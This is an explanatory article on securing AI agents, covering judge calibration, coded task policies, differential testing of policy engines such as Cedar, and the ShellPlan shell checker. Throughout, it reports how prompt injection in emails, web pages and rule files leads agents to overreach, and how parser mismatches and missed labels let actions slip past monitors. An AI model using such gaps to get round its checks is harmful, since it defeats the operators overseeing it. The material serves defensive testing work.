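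A judge's misses add up over a long task, just as false alarms do across the segments of a long document. If a judge misses 5 percent of violations and an agent attempts ten of them independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 percent. An operator can calibrate the judge on known violations, setting its threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a target. When Ray did this for 23 judges with a target of 5 percent, every one blocked everything. This was due more to the sample size than to the judges. The method allows for one more unseen miss, so n examples can't support a target below 1/(n + 1). A 5 percent target therefore needs at least 19 violations, and each calibration half contained only 17 or 18. At a target of 10 percent, one of the better judges missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of harmless instructions.

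Calibration also assumes that future violations resemble the earlier ones. In Ray's tests, adding a short piece of text to what the judges read raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next, an effect that scoring a judge on recorded conversations can't reveal. Ray ran an agent through 949 simulated episodes. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict gate cut this to 4, but it stopped 78 percent of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A more lenient gate stopped 12 percent of calls and left 30 successful attacks. In a paired rerun of 389 episodes, 22 attacks succeeded only when the lenient gate was on, and 5 only when the strict gate was on.

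### Narrow questions inside a coded policy

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine translation with judging and limit the damage a wrong judgement can do. For each task, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. It doesn't receive emails, web pages or other outside material at this stage, so instructions planted there can't reach it. Code then enforces the policy on every tool call.

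Suppose a user asks an assistant to refund the person who sent them money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, which would allow payments of any amount to any account. A Sapien policy can require the agent to read the transaction history first, then permit payment only to a sender and for an amount listed in last week's records.

Some conditions resist code, such as whether an email to Alice faithfully summarises a document. For these, the policy can put a yes-or-no question to a model and give it only the document and the draft. If D(s) is the coded test and m(s) the model's answer, the policy allows a call when both are true, so

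{s : D(s) and m(s)} ⊆ {s : D(s)}

If the model wrongly answers "yes", a bad summary can reach Alice, but the coded test still prevents a change of recipient or a second email. A wrong "no" blocks legitimate work.

Tiffany and colleagues measured security assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent and that every yes-or-no check returns "yes", so the figures show what the coded part achieves without the judge. On AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93.2 to 95.2 percent of attacks, depending on the model that wrote the policy, compared with 82.7 to 86.8 percent for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and attacks that misuse the tools each task needs, Sapien ruled out 64.6 percent in the full test, compared with 32.4 percent for the list. More than four fifths of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depended on meaning, such as false content in a file the agent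 was supposed to write.

With Sapien, agents finished only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without any policy. Several failures came from reading the request too literally. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database listed "London Luxury". A model check blocked an update to a "standing order" for rent because the bank's records listed it as a single payment. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, often longer than the task itself.

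The design still depends on an accurate translation, and here nobody reviews it because each policy is used for only one task. Tiffany and colleagues assume that the policy-writing model is uncompromised, but acknowledge that it can write policies that are too permissive or too strict. For example, if the user asks for a reply to Bob and the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, the policy permits a reply to either.

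The rule about outside material has an exception. When a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks on a web page, Sapien writes a further policy from that page once the agent has fetched it. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore edit the policy. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user has delegated the decision to the page, which is true, but a user may not realise how much they have delegated.

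### Where no exact rule exists

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding which requirements belong in an automatic check. They include whether the relevant facts are available before the action, whether the rule is definite, and whether a mistake would be hard to undo. For an agent that buys supplies, Koch rates "purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval" as highly enforceable. Koch gives a low rating to a requirement that supplier rankings stay fair, explainable and contestable, and assigns it to system design, audits and human review. Koch's method has not been tested in an experiment, but it fits Im's finding that even two people with the same policy often disagreed about compliance.

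The argument for using a model's judgement is strongest for cases between those two examples. No short formula can determine whether an email contains personal information or summarises a document faithfully, and a crude substitute, such as a list of forbidden words, would make its own mistakes. Without a model, the operator would have to let every such email through or have a person read each one. A model's answer is useful in these cases if its mistakes have limited consequences and someone has measured how often it makes them. But a model is a poor substitute for arithmetic, so the shop can total its refunds and look up an approval in code, and use the model to judge whether the customer's photograph shows a damaged parcel.

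Designers also disagree about how to handle unclear cases. Koch would send ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person by default. Sapien returns a refused call to the agent with the reason, because escalation would shift the work of enforcement to the user. On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84 percent of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, an allowed call followed only 31 percent of refusals. In the other cases, the refused call was usually the payment or message the task required, and the agent had no other way to complete it.

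## Testing whether two layers agree

Differential testing gives two programs the same input and compares what they do. For a guardrail, the two programs are usually the checker and the executor behind it. The method can reveal a mismatch before an accident or an attacker does, but the result depends on which inputs the tester tries and how the tester decides which behavior is correct.

### The procedure

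In the shop example, the gate must stop refunds over 100 dollars unless someone has approved them. A differential test of that gate has five steps.

1. Fix the rule and the state. The tester settles on one version of the rule and one set of records (exchange rates, earlier refunds, approvals) and restores those records before every run. Otherwise a difference might come from a leftover refund instead of a misreading.
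2. Generate inputs. These can come from real sessions, published faults, templates or random variation.
3. Collect the verdict and the effect. The tester runs the real gate, then separately gives the same request to the payment software in a test environment and records what it does.
4. Compare. The tester marks each over-allow and each over-block.
5. Reduce each difference to a cause. The tester shortens the input until any further cut makes the difference disappear, then groups the inputs that fail for the same reason. A thousand failing refunds may come from one line of code that ignores currencies.

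ParseGap follows this procedure for shell commands and found over-allows in all eight coding agents it tested. Li also set the predictions and scoring before running a later test on recorded sessions. This prevents a tester from redefining a violation after seeing the results, and one of Li's predictions failed.

### Cedar's model and its production code

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for authorization policies, which determine who may do what in an application. In a to-do list program, one policy might permit users to do anything with lists they own, and another might forbid interns from creating lists. When a user tries to do something, the application sends Cedar a request that names the user, the action and the resource. Cedar's rule for combining policies is

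allow ⇔ at least one permit policy is satisfied and no forbid policy is satisfied

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers check that the software follows this rule. They first wrote an executable model of Cedar in Lean that takes policies, data and a request and returns a decision. The model has 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 for the production code in Rust, so a person can realistically read it and judge whether it defines Cedar correctly. Unlike the model, the Rust code includes optimizations, detailed error messages and a parser.

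The developers then proved that the model denies a request if no permit policy applies, that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, and that the order of the policies makes no difference. Cedar also has a validator, which checks policies against a schema before use. The developers proved that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a user.

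These proofs cover the model but not the Rust code that customers run. To check whether the two agree, the developers generate random policies, data and requests, give them to both programs, and compare the outputs. In 2024 each of these tests ran for six hours a day. Käldström (2026), in *Verifying Cedar Policy’s correctness with property-based and differential response testing*, puts the nightly run at about 12 hours, and Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, reports about 100 million tests a night.

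A proof about the production code would be stronger than any number of tests. Disselkoen and colleagues considered deploying code generated from the Lean model, but few developers know Lean and the generated code would have been hard to debug. They also considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but the available tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library.

The random inputs have to fit together. If a program generated policies, data and requests independently, most policies would refer to users or attributes that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the error handling. Cedar's main generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that fits it, then policies and requests that refer to the data. The tests reached every line of the code, but 35.5 percent of the conditions in one typical run were still simply "true" or "false". The developers added another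 generator, and its comparable share was 9.7 percent.

### What the proofs and tests found

Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator, and testing exposed 21 others. One of the four made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed it because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

| Test | What it compares or checks | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
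| Authorizer parity | Decisions of the Rust code and the Lean model | 6 |
| Validator parity | Validation results of the Rust code and the Lean model | 4 |
| Parser round trip | A policy before and after conversion to text and back | 6 |
| Formatter round trip | The same, with automatic formatting in between | 2 |
| Validation soundness | Whether an accepted policy causes a type error | 3 |

In one of the authorizer bugs, the two programs computed the length of a string differently. An "é" made from an "e" and a separate accent is three bytes, two Unicode characters or one visible character, depending on what a program counts. Each count was reasonable, and the disagreement showed that nobody had decided which one the specification should require. The developers eventually dropped the feature because it confused users more than it helped them.

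In another case the error was in the model, which rejected a valid abbreviation in internet addresses. When two programs give different results, at least one of them needs attention, but someone still has to work out which.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. Three needed inputs that the generators were very unlikely to produce, three needed malformed inputs that they never produced, and three were in functions that no test called. Käldström gave the same totals, 21 and nine, in April 2026, so they probably aren't up to date.

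AWS has since extended the method to a service that compares whole policy sets. The service translates two sets into logic, and a solver searches for a request that one allows and the other denies. If no such request exists, the sets agree on every possible request, which random testing can't establish. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, reports that proofs revealed subtle errors in the translation. The proofs took 505 hours of work, compared with 158 for the models. They assume that the solver is correct and the data is well formed. The production service is again written in Rust, and daily random tests check it against the Lean version.

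### When the application supplies the wrong facts

Cedar's tests give both programs the same policies, data and request, so they can't show whether the data was right. According to Cedar's documentation, the application has to gather all the relevant information and send it with the request. The application must also authenticate its users, since Cedar can't check whether a request that names Alice came from her.

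Cedar's *Security requirement* on normalization gives an example. Suppose a service accepts an object's identifier with or without dashes, and in upper or lower case, but a forbid policy names the object in only one of these forms. If the application passes on the identifier as the caller typed it, the forbid policy may not match, and a broader permit policy can then give the caller access to the object. A parity test would still pass, because the Lean model would return the same decision as the Rust code.

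Cedar deliberately lacks the string operations a policy's author would need to handle this. Those operations would interfere with automated reasoning about policies, and the author may be a customer who doesn't know the service's formatting rules. The application therefore has to choose one form of each identifier and convert every request to use it.

Errors can also remove a protection. According to Cedar's security guide, Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. For example, a policy that forbids refunds to customers with a high risk score has no effect on a customer whose record contains no score. The validator can catch this mistake beforehand if the application uses it and then sends data that fits the schema.

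A test that covers these faults has to start earlier in the chain. For the shop, that means submitting a refund through the same form customers use, recording what the policy engine receives, and checking what the payment software does.

### Choosing an oracle

| Oracle | Where the expected answer comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference implementation | A program whose behaviour serves as the standard | Its mistakes become expected answers |
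| Formal model | A short executable definition | It can misstate the intention or leave parts out |
| Observed effects | Monitors on a test machine | They miss whatever they don't monitor |
| Human labels | People who apply the policy to each case | People disagree, and labels are expensive |

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) used expected answers from outside sources to test a prototype that chooses among possible actions according to policies. The first set of answers came from Gatekeeper, a library of Kubernetes policies that includes sample cases and the correct verdict for each. Chernov's rule language could express 28 of the library's 49 policies, and on those the prototype initially matched 37 of 42 verdicts.

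All five failures involved exemptions. For example, a rule might deny any program with special privileges unless that same program is on an exemption list. Chernov's language could test a condition on the request as a whole, but not on an individual program within it. Chernov writes that inspection would not have revealed this limitation. After a repair, the prototype matched all 42 cases. This confirms the repair but is weaker evidence about new cases, because Chernov had already seen these 42.

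For a second test, Chernov used Cedar's own command-line program as the reference implementation. The prototype matched it on 78 of 81 requests, or 96 percent. But Cedar denied 71 of the 81, so a program that denied everything would have scored 88 percent. The prototype matched all 71 denials and only seven of the ten approvals. Testers should therefore report agreement on approvals and denials separately.

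Translating the Cedar policies had already exposed a more serious fault. The prototype allowed any request that no forbid policy matched, so permit policies had no effect.

The most direct way to test whether two layers agree is to run a command and observe its effects, because agreement is defined in terms of effects. The tester then doesn't have to rely on a reference program being right about what the command does. But the test needs an isolated environment that behaves like the real one, and some effects, such as a bank's response to a payment, are hard to reproduce there.

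Human labels can establish what a policy was meant to permit, but in Im's study of customer-service agents, human reviewers and judge models both disagreed about compliance. A person can instead write a reference policy once and use a solver to compare other policies with it. *AutoCedar* (2026) tests generated Cedar policies this way on 200 cases. The system's policies were equivalent to the reference in 89.0 percent of cases, compared with 66.0 percent when the same language model wrote policies directly.

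### How two components can agree and both be wrong

Two programs can make the same mistake if they share a library, an input or a developer's misunderstanding. For example, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe share a parsing library that hides commands from both.

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, test agreement using a shared input. Their monitor, C-Trace, checks agents against four principles of European data protection law, such as obtaining consent before using personal data for marketing. They wrote the policy in three languages. The Python version matched the second version on all 720 test sessions and the third on all 400 sessions used in that comparison.

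All three versions depend on an extractor that labels the personal data in each message or tool call. When Kahani and colleagues made the extractor miss 10 percent of the data categories at random, up to 12 percent of violations got past the monitor, depending on the agent and the type of attack. With half the categories missing, up to 60 percent got past. Comparing the three versions wouldn't reveal these misses, because each would correctly apply the policy to the same incomplete labels.

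Kahani and colleagues wrote a separate oracle, which doesn't use the monitor's rules, to decide which attacks had succeeded. They also had a language model judge 251 violations using the text of the law. The model agreed with the oracle on 88 percent of them, but on only 71 percent of those about consent. They attribute the lower figure to real ambiguity about when consent is necessary, a question that comparing implementations could not settle.

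A match can also reflect how the developers built the test. In *Context Is Not Authority* (2026), a prototype for governing financial agents matched the reference on all 616 cases, but its developers had used those cases to write the code that connects the two programs. The paper therefore describes the result as implementation parity, not independent correctness.

Comparing only "allow" and "deny" can also hide which check caused a refusal. In *Who May Release, Who Must Repair* (2026), three implementations agreed on authorization and delivery in 1,008 generated cases. But in a case meant to trigger a check on the order of records, a timestamp check fired first in every implementation. The refusal was correct, but the test hadn't shown that the ordering check works. If a later version relaxed the timestamp check, a fault in the ordering check could start to affect decisions. Recording the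 reason for each decision shows which check fired.

### Conformance suites and property-based tests

A conformance suite is a fixed set of inputs and expected answers that any implementation can run. The Gatekeeper cases and the official JSON Schema tests are both examples. Cedar's developers save a reduced set of their random inputs for the same purpose. According to Käldström, this collection has made it feasible to rewrite Cedar's authorizer in Go.

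A guardrail's test suite has to check more than the verdict. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) requires its tests to show that a matching policy changes the exchange between agent and tool, and that the agent receives the changed result. A suite that checked only the verdict would have missed the failure in Qwen Code, where "ask" was the correct answer but a later step discarded it.

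In a property-based test, the developer states something that should hold for every input, and a program searches for exceptions, so nobody has to write an expected answer for each input. Cedar's round-trip tests, for example, convert a policy to text and back and check that the result is the same policy. For the shop, a useful property is that raising the amount of a refund never changes "deny" to "allow". A gate that reads "1.500" as one and a half might fail that test even if nobody had thought to include "1.500" in a conformance suite.

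Sometimes the inputs are few enough to test completely. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) compares a monitor with an independent evaluator on every sequence of up to four events drawn from six types. There are 6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ = 1,554 such sequences, and checking the verdict after each event gave 5,910 comparisons with no mismatches. But an approval remains valid for six steps, so four events are too few to test whether it expires on time. The developers tested expiry separately with 35 longer cases, and they note that these tests don't prove agreement for sequences of unlimited length.

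### Comparing tokenizers and normalized text

A tokenizer parity test checks whether two components split text the same way. It is simplest when their tokenizers should be identical, as when a team trains a guard model with one library and runs it with another. The tester gives both libraries the same varied texts and compares the resulting tokens, and any difference is a fault.

If the guard model and the protected model use different tokenizers by design, their token lists will nearly always differ, so the tester has to compare what should still match. Converting each list back to text shows whether either tokenizer has dropped or altered characters. Counting the tokens shows whether the text fits each model's context window. Changing only the spacing or line breaks shows whether the guard model's verdict depends on how its tokenizer divides the words. The sample should include several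 languages, code, tables and text copied from PDFs, because clean English prose is unlikely to reveal many problems.

To compare raw with normalized text, the tester has the guard model score each text x twice and collects the cases where

verdict(x) ≠ verdict(norm(x))

A person then reviews each disagreement. If the guard model catches a harmful text only after normalization, it should be screening the normalized version. If it blocks a harmless text only after normalization, the conversion may have changed the meaning, as when 2⁵ becomes 25. The tester should also run the protected model on both versions, since that model may follow an instruction in one and ignore it in the other.

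The same idea works for Cedar's identifiers. A test can submit every identifier form the service accepts for one object and require the same decision each time. This would catch the missing conversion, which comparing Rust and Lean cannot detect.

### Testing whether a permission was necessary

The tests so far take the specification as given. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses differential testing to check whether a specification grants too much access. Coding agents read rule files that explain how to build and test a project's software. A prompt injection in such a file can lead the agent to request access it doesn't need.

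Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the project's rule file includes an instruction to upload an archive first. Aletheia uses a language model to translate the file into separate permissions, in this case three: to read the archive, run the transfer program and contact the destination. It runs the task in a sandbox once with all three permissions, then three more times, removing a different one each time. A file with n permissions therefore needs n + 1 runs. Every run starts from the same project and rule file, and functional tests check the finished code.

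If Y is the result with all permissions, Y₋ₚ the result without permission p, and A and A₋ₚ the access that the sandbox allows in each run, then

p is unnecessary ⇔ Y passes, Y₋ₚ passes, and A₋ₚ is strictly smaller than A

The last condition matters because permissions can overlap. Removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder.

Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files in the evaluation and three of 85 harmless ones, or 3.5 percent. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. Every run used the same model and the same small renaming task. Few attacks involve anything that renaming a function requires, which makes the perfect detection rate less surprising. A file for a project that publishes software would need a test task that includes publishing, or Aletheia might flag a legitimate permission.

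A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan. And even if an agent can do without each of two permissions separately, it may still need one of them. For example, an agent with two editing tools can still work if it loses one, but not if it loses both.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose a checker and an executor disagree with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

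(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If two layers agree in all 3,000 trials, a tester can put their rate of disagreement below about 0.1 percent. Agreement in 30,000 trials would lower that bound to 0.01 percent. Aletheia detected all 314 attack files, which puts its miss rate below about 1 percent for similar files.

The upper bound on the over-allow rate depends on how many trials count. Li's replacement checker, ShellPlan, admitted 348 commands from recorded sessions, with no over-allows outside stated exceptions. Li gives an upper bound of 1.09 percent, a little higher than 3/348 because it comes from a more cautious formula. When Li counted only commands from the part of each session where the replay still matched the recorded output and exit code, 58 commands remained and the bound rose to 6.21 percent.

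The 348 commands came from 44 sessions, and commands within a session tend to be similar. If all the commands in a session passed or failed together, there would be only 44 independent trials, and the bound would be about 7 percent. The correct bound is probably between that and the one calculated by treating all 348 commands as independent.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If the two components agree on all 3,000 test inputs, they probably disagree on less than 0.1 percent of inputs drawn that way, but there may still be some on which they disagree. An attacker who knows one such input can submit it every time, and the components will then disagree on all of the attacker's requests.

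Very large numbers of tests don't remove this problem. If a random test has a one in ten billion chance of triggering a fault, 100 million tests a night would take 100 nights on average to trigger it once. Someone who reads the source code might find the fault in an afternoon. Random testing missed a fault of this kind that made Cedar's validator run endlessly, but a proof exposed it. Cedar's test generator also favours inputs that reach untested code, which helps find bugs. But this means the tests are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the 3/n formula doesn't strictly apply.

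A proof or a complete enumeration is stronger evidence when an adversary chooses the inputs. Where neither is practical, testers can try to break the system themselves and report how much they knew and how long they tried. In *If Agents Were Angels*, for example, the simulated attacker didn't know the policy or how the system enforced it, so the results can't show how the system would fare against an attacker who did.

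### Updates and multiple executors

A test result applies only to the versions tested. An update to a parser, shell, tokenizer, guard model or tool can introduce a disagreement even if nobody changes the policy. The usual protection is a regression test, which reruns saved inputs after each update and compares the new results with the old ones. Cedar's saved inputs caught faults in early versions of two new features before developers merged the code, without waiting for the nightly run. Käldström reports that the project doesn't release a version unless its differential and property-based tests pass. A new feature also needs a Lean model before it can lose its experimental status.

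Saved inputs mainly catch known faults that return, so Cedar's developers also generate new inputs every night. Whenever they find and fix a disagreement, they can add the input that revealed it to the saved set.

With a guard model, the tester has to compare individual verdicts, because an average can hide changes. Suppose an old and a new version each catch 950 of 1,000 harmful texts, but the new one misses 30 that the old one caught and catches 30 that the old one missed. If the 30 new misses all concern medical advice, a hospital has lost a protection it relied on.

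An update to the agent's model can also expose a weak guardrail, because a system may depend on the model's refusals without its operator realizing, and the new version may not refuse. Kahani and colleagues therefore had their test agent carry out every request, to test what the monitor could do alone.

Each checker also needs testing with every executor behind it. vLLM's first fix made its checker parse addresses the same way as one HTTP client, but another client still parsed them differently. The shop might send refunds to cards, bank accounts and gift vouchers through three separate programs. If the gate has two modes, there are six combinations to test, because passing the tests for card refunds doesn't show how the voucher program reads "1.500".

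The number of combinations to test grows quickly when one policy serves many products. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that compiles 237 agent definitions from one source into the formats of seven coding tools, producing up to 1,659 files. Each tool has its own code for reading them. The paper's tests check whether the system rejects altered files, forbidden tools and blocked commands. A test of agreement would also have to load each file into its intended tool and observe what that tool permits. A new executor needs the same tests before it goes into service, even if the checker has not changed.

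## Designs in which the checked version is the one that runs

Testing can show that a checker and an executor agree, but an update to either one can separate them again. Some developers avoid the problem by giving the executor nothing to reinterpret. One program parses the input, the checker examines the parsed result, and the executor acts on that same result. For an input s, the two arrangements are

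two readings: check(parse₁(s)), then execute(parse₂(s))

one reading: P = parse(s), then check(P), then execute(P)

In the shop, the gate might convert the text "1.500" into a number and pass only that number to the payment software. The gate could still apply the wrong number convention and read the text as one and a half euros. The shop would then pay the customer one and a half euros, which is too little but still within the limit.

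### Sharing a parser or converting first

A simpler repair is to have the checker use the executor's parser, as vLLM did after its first address fault. This needs few changes to existing software, but the program still parses the string twice. Agreement therefore depends on both calls using the same version and options and, for a shell command, the same variables and files. The repair also doesn't help when a second executor has its own parser, as vLLM's asynchronous download method does.

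Another option is to convert the input to canonical form, check the converted text, and pass that text to the executor. This removes differences in spelling, such as `..` in a file path. But the executor still has to parse the converted text, so every executor must read the canonical form the same way. Conversion also can't correct a bad comparison, such as a prefix test on host names.

Parsing the input only once removes the second reading, but a program may still do more with its arguments than the checker expects, or a file may change after the check. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that addresses the second problem. The gate receives a typed action, which is a structured record of the operation, its arguments, the program's identity and where its file paths lead. Approval produces a single-use credential that covers the full list of arguments, the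 content and the file system's own identifiers for the files. The credential therefore fails if someone swaps a file or changes an argument after the approval. In Jing's tests, 25 of 65 commands escaped their limits without the gate and none did with it, and the gate blocked no harmless commands.

Jing also found a disagreement that a single parse doesn't prevent. Two components that produced typed actions used the same field for different purposes, so the gate returned opposite results for the same request depending on which component sent it. A typed format therefore needs to define each field's meaning as well as its type.

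Exact values can also make a model's judgement unnecessary. In *One Word Opens the Gate*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) found that a coded rule applied to parsed values decided every case correctly under all six policies they tested, although they had built the cases to state the relevant facts explicitly.

### How ShellPlan compiles a command

ShellPlan, the replacement checker that Li designed, applies the single-parse principle to the shell commands that coding agents already write. It accepts a restricted part of Bash and either compiles a line into a typed plan or escalates it. For example, `grep -n total sales.csv | head -n 5` finds the lines that contain "total" and displays the first five. The plan contains two commands, each with a separate list of arguments, and an instruction to send the first one's output to the second. Each command c in a plan has the form

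c = ⟨A, w₀ w₁ … wₙ, R⟩

where A holds any variables set for that command, w₀ names the program, w₁ to wₙ are its arguments, and R lists its redirections. The program's name has to appear literally in the line. The arguments may contain variables, wildcards or nested commands, and each nested command gets a plan of its own.

ShellPlan starts each program through `execve`, the operating-system call that takes a program and a list of arguments. No shell is involved, so a space or semicolon inside an argument is an ordinary character. But ShellPlan has to do some of the shell's work itself. For `wc -l $REPORT`, it inserts the variable's value and splits it at spaces as Bash would, then checks the resulting arguments again before starting `wc`.

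ShellPlan's specifications cover 20 standard utilities and list the options and number of file names that each may receive. The rules for the sorting program, for example, leave out the option that names an output file. ShellPlan escalates anything not on the list, so an option that Li overlooked causes an unnecessary refusal. Mistral Vibe's guardrails list forbidden arguments instead, so an overlooked option lets through a command that should have been stopped.

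Other rules limit what the project folder can influence. ShellPlan won't run a utility stored in that folder, since a project could supply its own version of `ls`. Some Git settings make Git start other programs, so ShellPlan inspects the project's settings before running Git and stops if any isn't on an allowlist. To keep the settings from changing between the check and their use, ShellPlan doesn't allow programs without a specification in the same pipeline as Git, or let the pipeline's other commands redirect output to a file. ShellPlan never changes the operating-system sandbox.

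### Two guarantees and their assumptions

Li proves that ShellPlan runs only the plan it has checked. If ShellPlan refuses a line at the initial check, none of the line's commands start. If it admits the line, every process it starts directly is either a command from the plan that passed all the checks or a fixed, read-only probe of settings. No part of the original line reaches a shell.

The second guarantee limits what a plan can do. If every program in an admitted plan has a specification, the plan can write only to approved redirection targets, temporary files for sorting, and Git's index. It can start only the programs in the plan, the probes, and any helper programs that the user's trusted settings specify.

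This second guarantee assumes that everything outside the project folder is trustworthy, including installed programs, the user's settings and inherited environment variables. It also makes the more demanding assumption that each utility behaves as its specification says. Each utility parses its own arguments, so a wrong specification would recreate a parser differential, this time between ShellPlan and the utility. For example, ShellPlan might treat a word as an option's value while the utility treats it as the name of a file to write.

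Li tested this assumption on 1,213 options and found no disagreement about whether an option takes the next word as its value. An earlier round of testing had found nine disagreements. Git started no unexpected programs in 765 monitored runs with the permitted settings. These results apply only to the versions that Li tested.

Neither guarantee covers reading, so an allowed command could display a password file from outside the project. The proofs also apply to a formal model, so the working program can still contain mistakes. Line-by-line reviews of two earlier versions found 33 faults, 14 of which affected security.

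### What ShellPlan stops and what it costs

Under read-only rules, ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack cases that Li had used to test the eight commercial and open-source checkers. A gate that accepts only a small part of Bash will refuse most unusual syntax, whatever its other merits. Among the everyday commands, ShellPlan escalated 12 of the 161 read-only ones (7 percent) and over-allowed none of the other 316. Mistral Vibe and Codex CLI, which over-allowed the fewest commands of the eight products, each escalated more than twice as many read-only commands as ShellPlan.

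ShellPlan is much less useful for changing files through the shell. When it had permission to write in the project, it allowed only two of the 20 ordinary project changes that Codex's sandbox permits, or four with a broader list of commands.

Li also ran ten language models on 19 tasks each, under four arrangements. Nine tasks contained attacks, six were standard development tasks, and four included deliberate requests for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. The three gates had the same permissions, and nobody was available to approve commands, so any escalated command failed. The model judge was DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

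| Gate | Successful attacks (of 90) | Standard tasks completed (of 60) | Unsupported-syntax tasks completed (of 40) | All harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 53 | 40 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 45 | 39 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Model judge | 6 | 50 | 37 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

Roo Code's gate prevented only six attacks and caused nine harmless tasks to fail. The model judge is the stronger alternative. It preserved 13 more tasks than ShellPlan, but let six attacks through and added about six seconds to a typical task. None of the 90 attack attempts against ShellPlan succeeded, but the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 4 percent.

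Most of the lost work came from smaller models. Without a gate, the six frontier models completed all 60 of their harmless tasks. With ShellPlan, they completed 56, including every standard task. The four smaller models dropped from 33 of 40 to 18. ShellPlan refused at least one command in 54 harmless runs, and the agents still finished 36 of those tasks, usually by rewriting the command. Smaller models were worse at this. The overall figure of 74 gives a lot of weight to the tasks that Li designed to provoke refusals. On the standard tasks, the difference between 53 and 49 could be due to chance.

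### Why `cd` stopped every OpenHands command

Recorded sessions give a better idea of everyday coverage. In sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps (75.2 percent), and Codex CLI admitted 73.0 percent. But in sessions from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, ShellPlan admitted none of 108.

All 345 commands in the OpenHands sessions began with `cd`, which changes the working folder, followed by `&&` and the main command. ShellPlan doesn't support `cd`, so it escalated the whole line even when the rest was a harmless search.

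A design that starts programs directly can't handle `cd` in the usual way. Each process has its own working directory, and a program can't change the directory of the process that started it, so a shell has to carry out `cd` itself. After a `cd`, `notes.txt` may refer to a different file and Git may act on a different repository, so ShellPlan would have to apply the new directory to every later check.

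Li proposes this as an extension. The other common obstacle was `nl`, a line-numbering program missing from the read-only list. Together, `cd` and `nl` caused 198 of the 221 read-only escalations across both sets of sessions. If ShellPlan had supported both and nothing else had stopped those lines, it would have admitted 96 percent of the read-only steps. An agent's developers could also send the working folder as a separate field instead of putting `cd` in every command.

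### Where ShellPlan and Bash still differ

ShellPlan replaces the shell, so it also has to produce the results that a language model expects from Bash. On the SWE-bench sessions, all 343 commands that Li compared gave the same output in ShellPlan as in Bash. Li also used NL2Bash, a collection of Bash commands with English descriptions. ShellPlan admitted only 434 of 1,523 commands, and one of those produced a real difference in meaning.

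ShellPlan gives some commands nested inside a pipeline an empty input where Bash would give them the pipeline's data, so some text is missing from the output. A second mismatch changes the spelling of the working folder's path under unusual starting conditions. Neither causes a forbidden effect, but an agent that receives an empty result may wrongly conclude there was nothing to find.

A third fault matters for security. With project writing enabled, ShellPlan did not recognise an unusually arranged folder as Git's records and let commands change files in it. In a follow-up with 52 commands, those changes caused planted code to run 20 times under Bash and never under ShellPlan. The main danger is therefore that someone later uses Git in that folder without ShellPlan.

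### Failing closed and approval fatigue

ShellPlan and Jing's gate both fail closed by refusing or escalating whatever they can't interpret. This causes delays instead of damage, but a strict rule can hide another fault. One rule in Jing's gate sent every action without a file path to review, including actions whose path the software had failed to extract. When Jing relaxed the rule, the gate permitted one such action instead of sending it to review. Anyone who loosens a gate to reduce prompts should therefore rerun its tests.

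Escalation protects the user only if someone reads the prompt, and people pay less attention when they have to answer too many prompts, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each coding session displayed a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

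The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers, and Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default. Other evidence suggests that people do somewhat better, though not well. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40 to 67 percent of the overreaching actions that appeared in prompts, depending on the permission scheme.

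If reviewers tire, escalating more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 coding-agent actions and a reviewer whose reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

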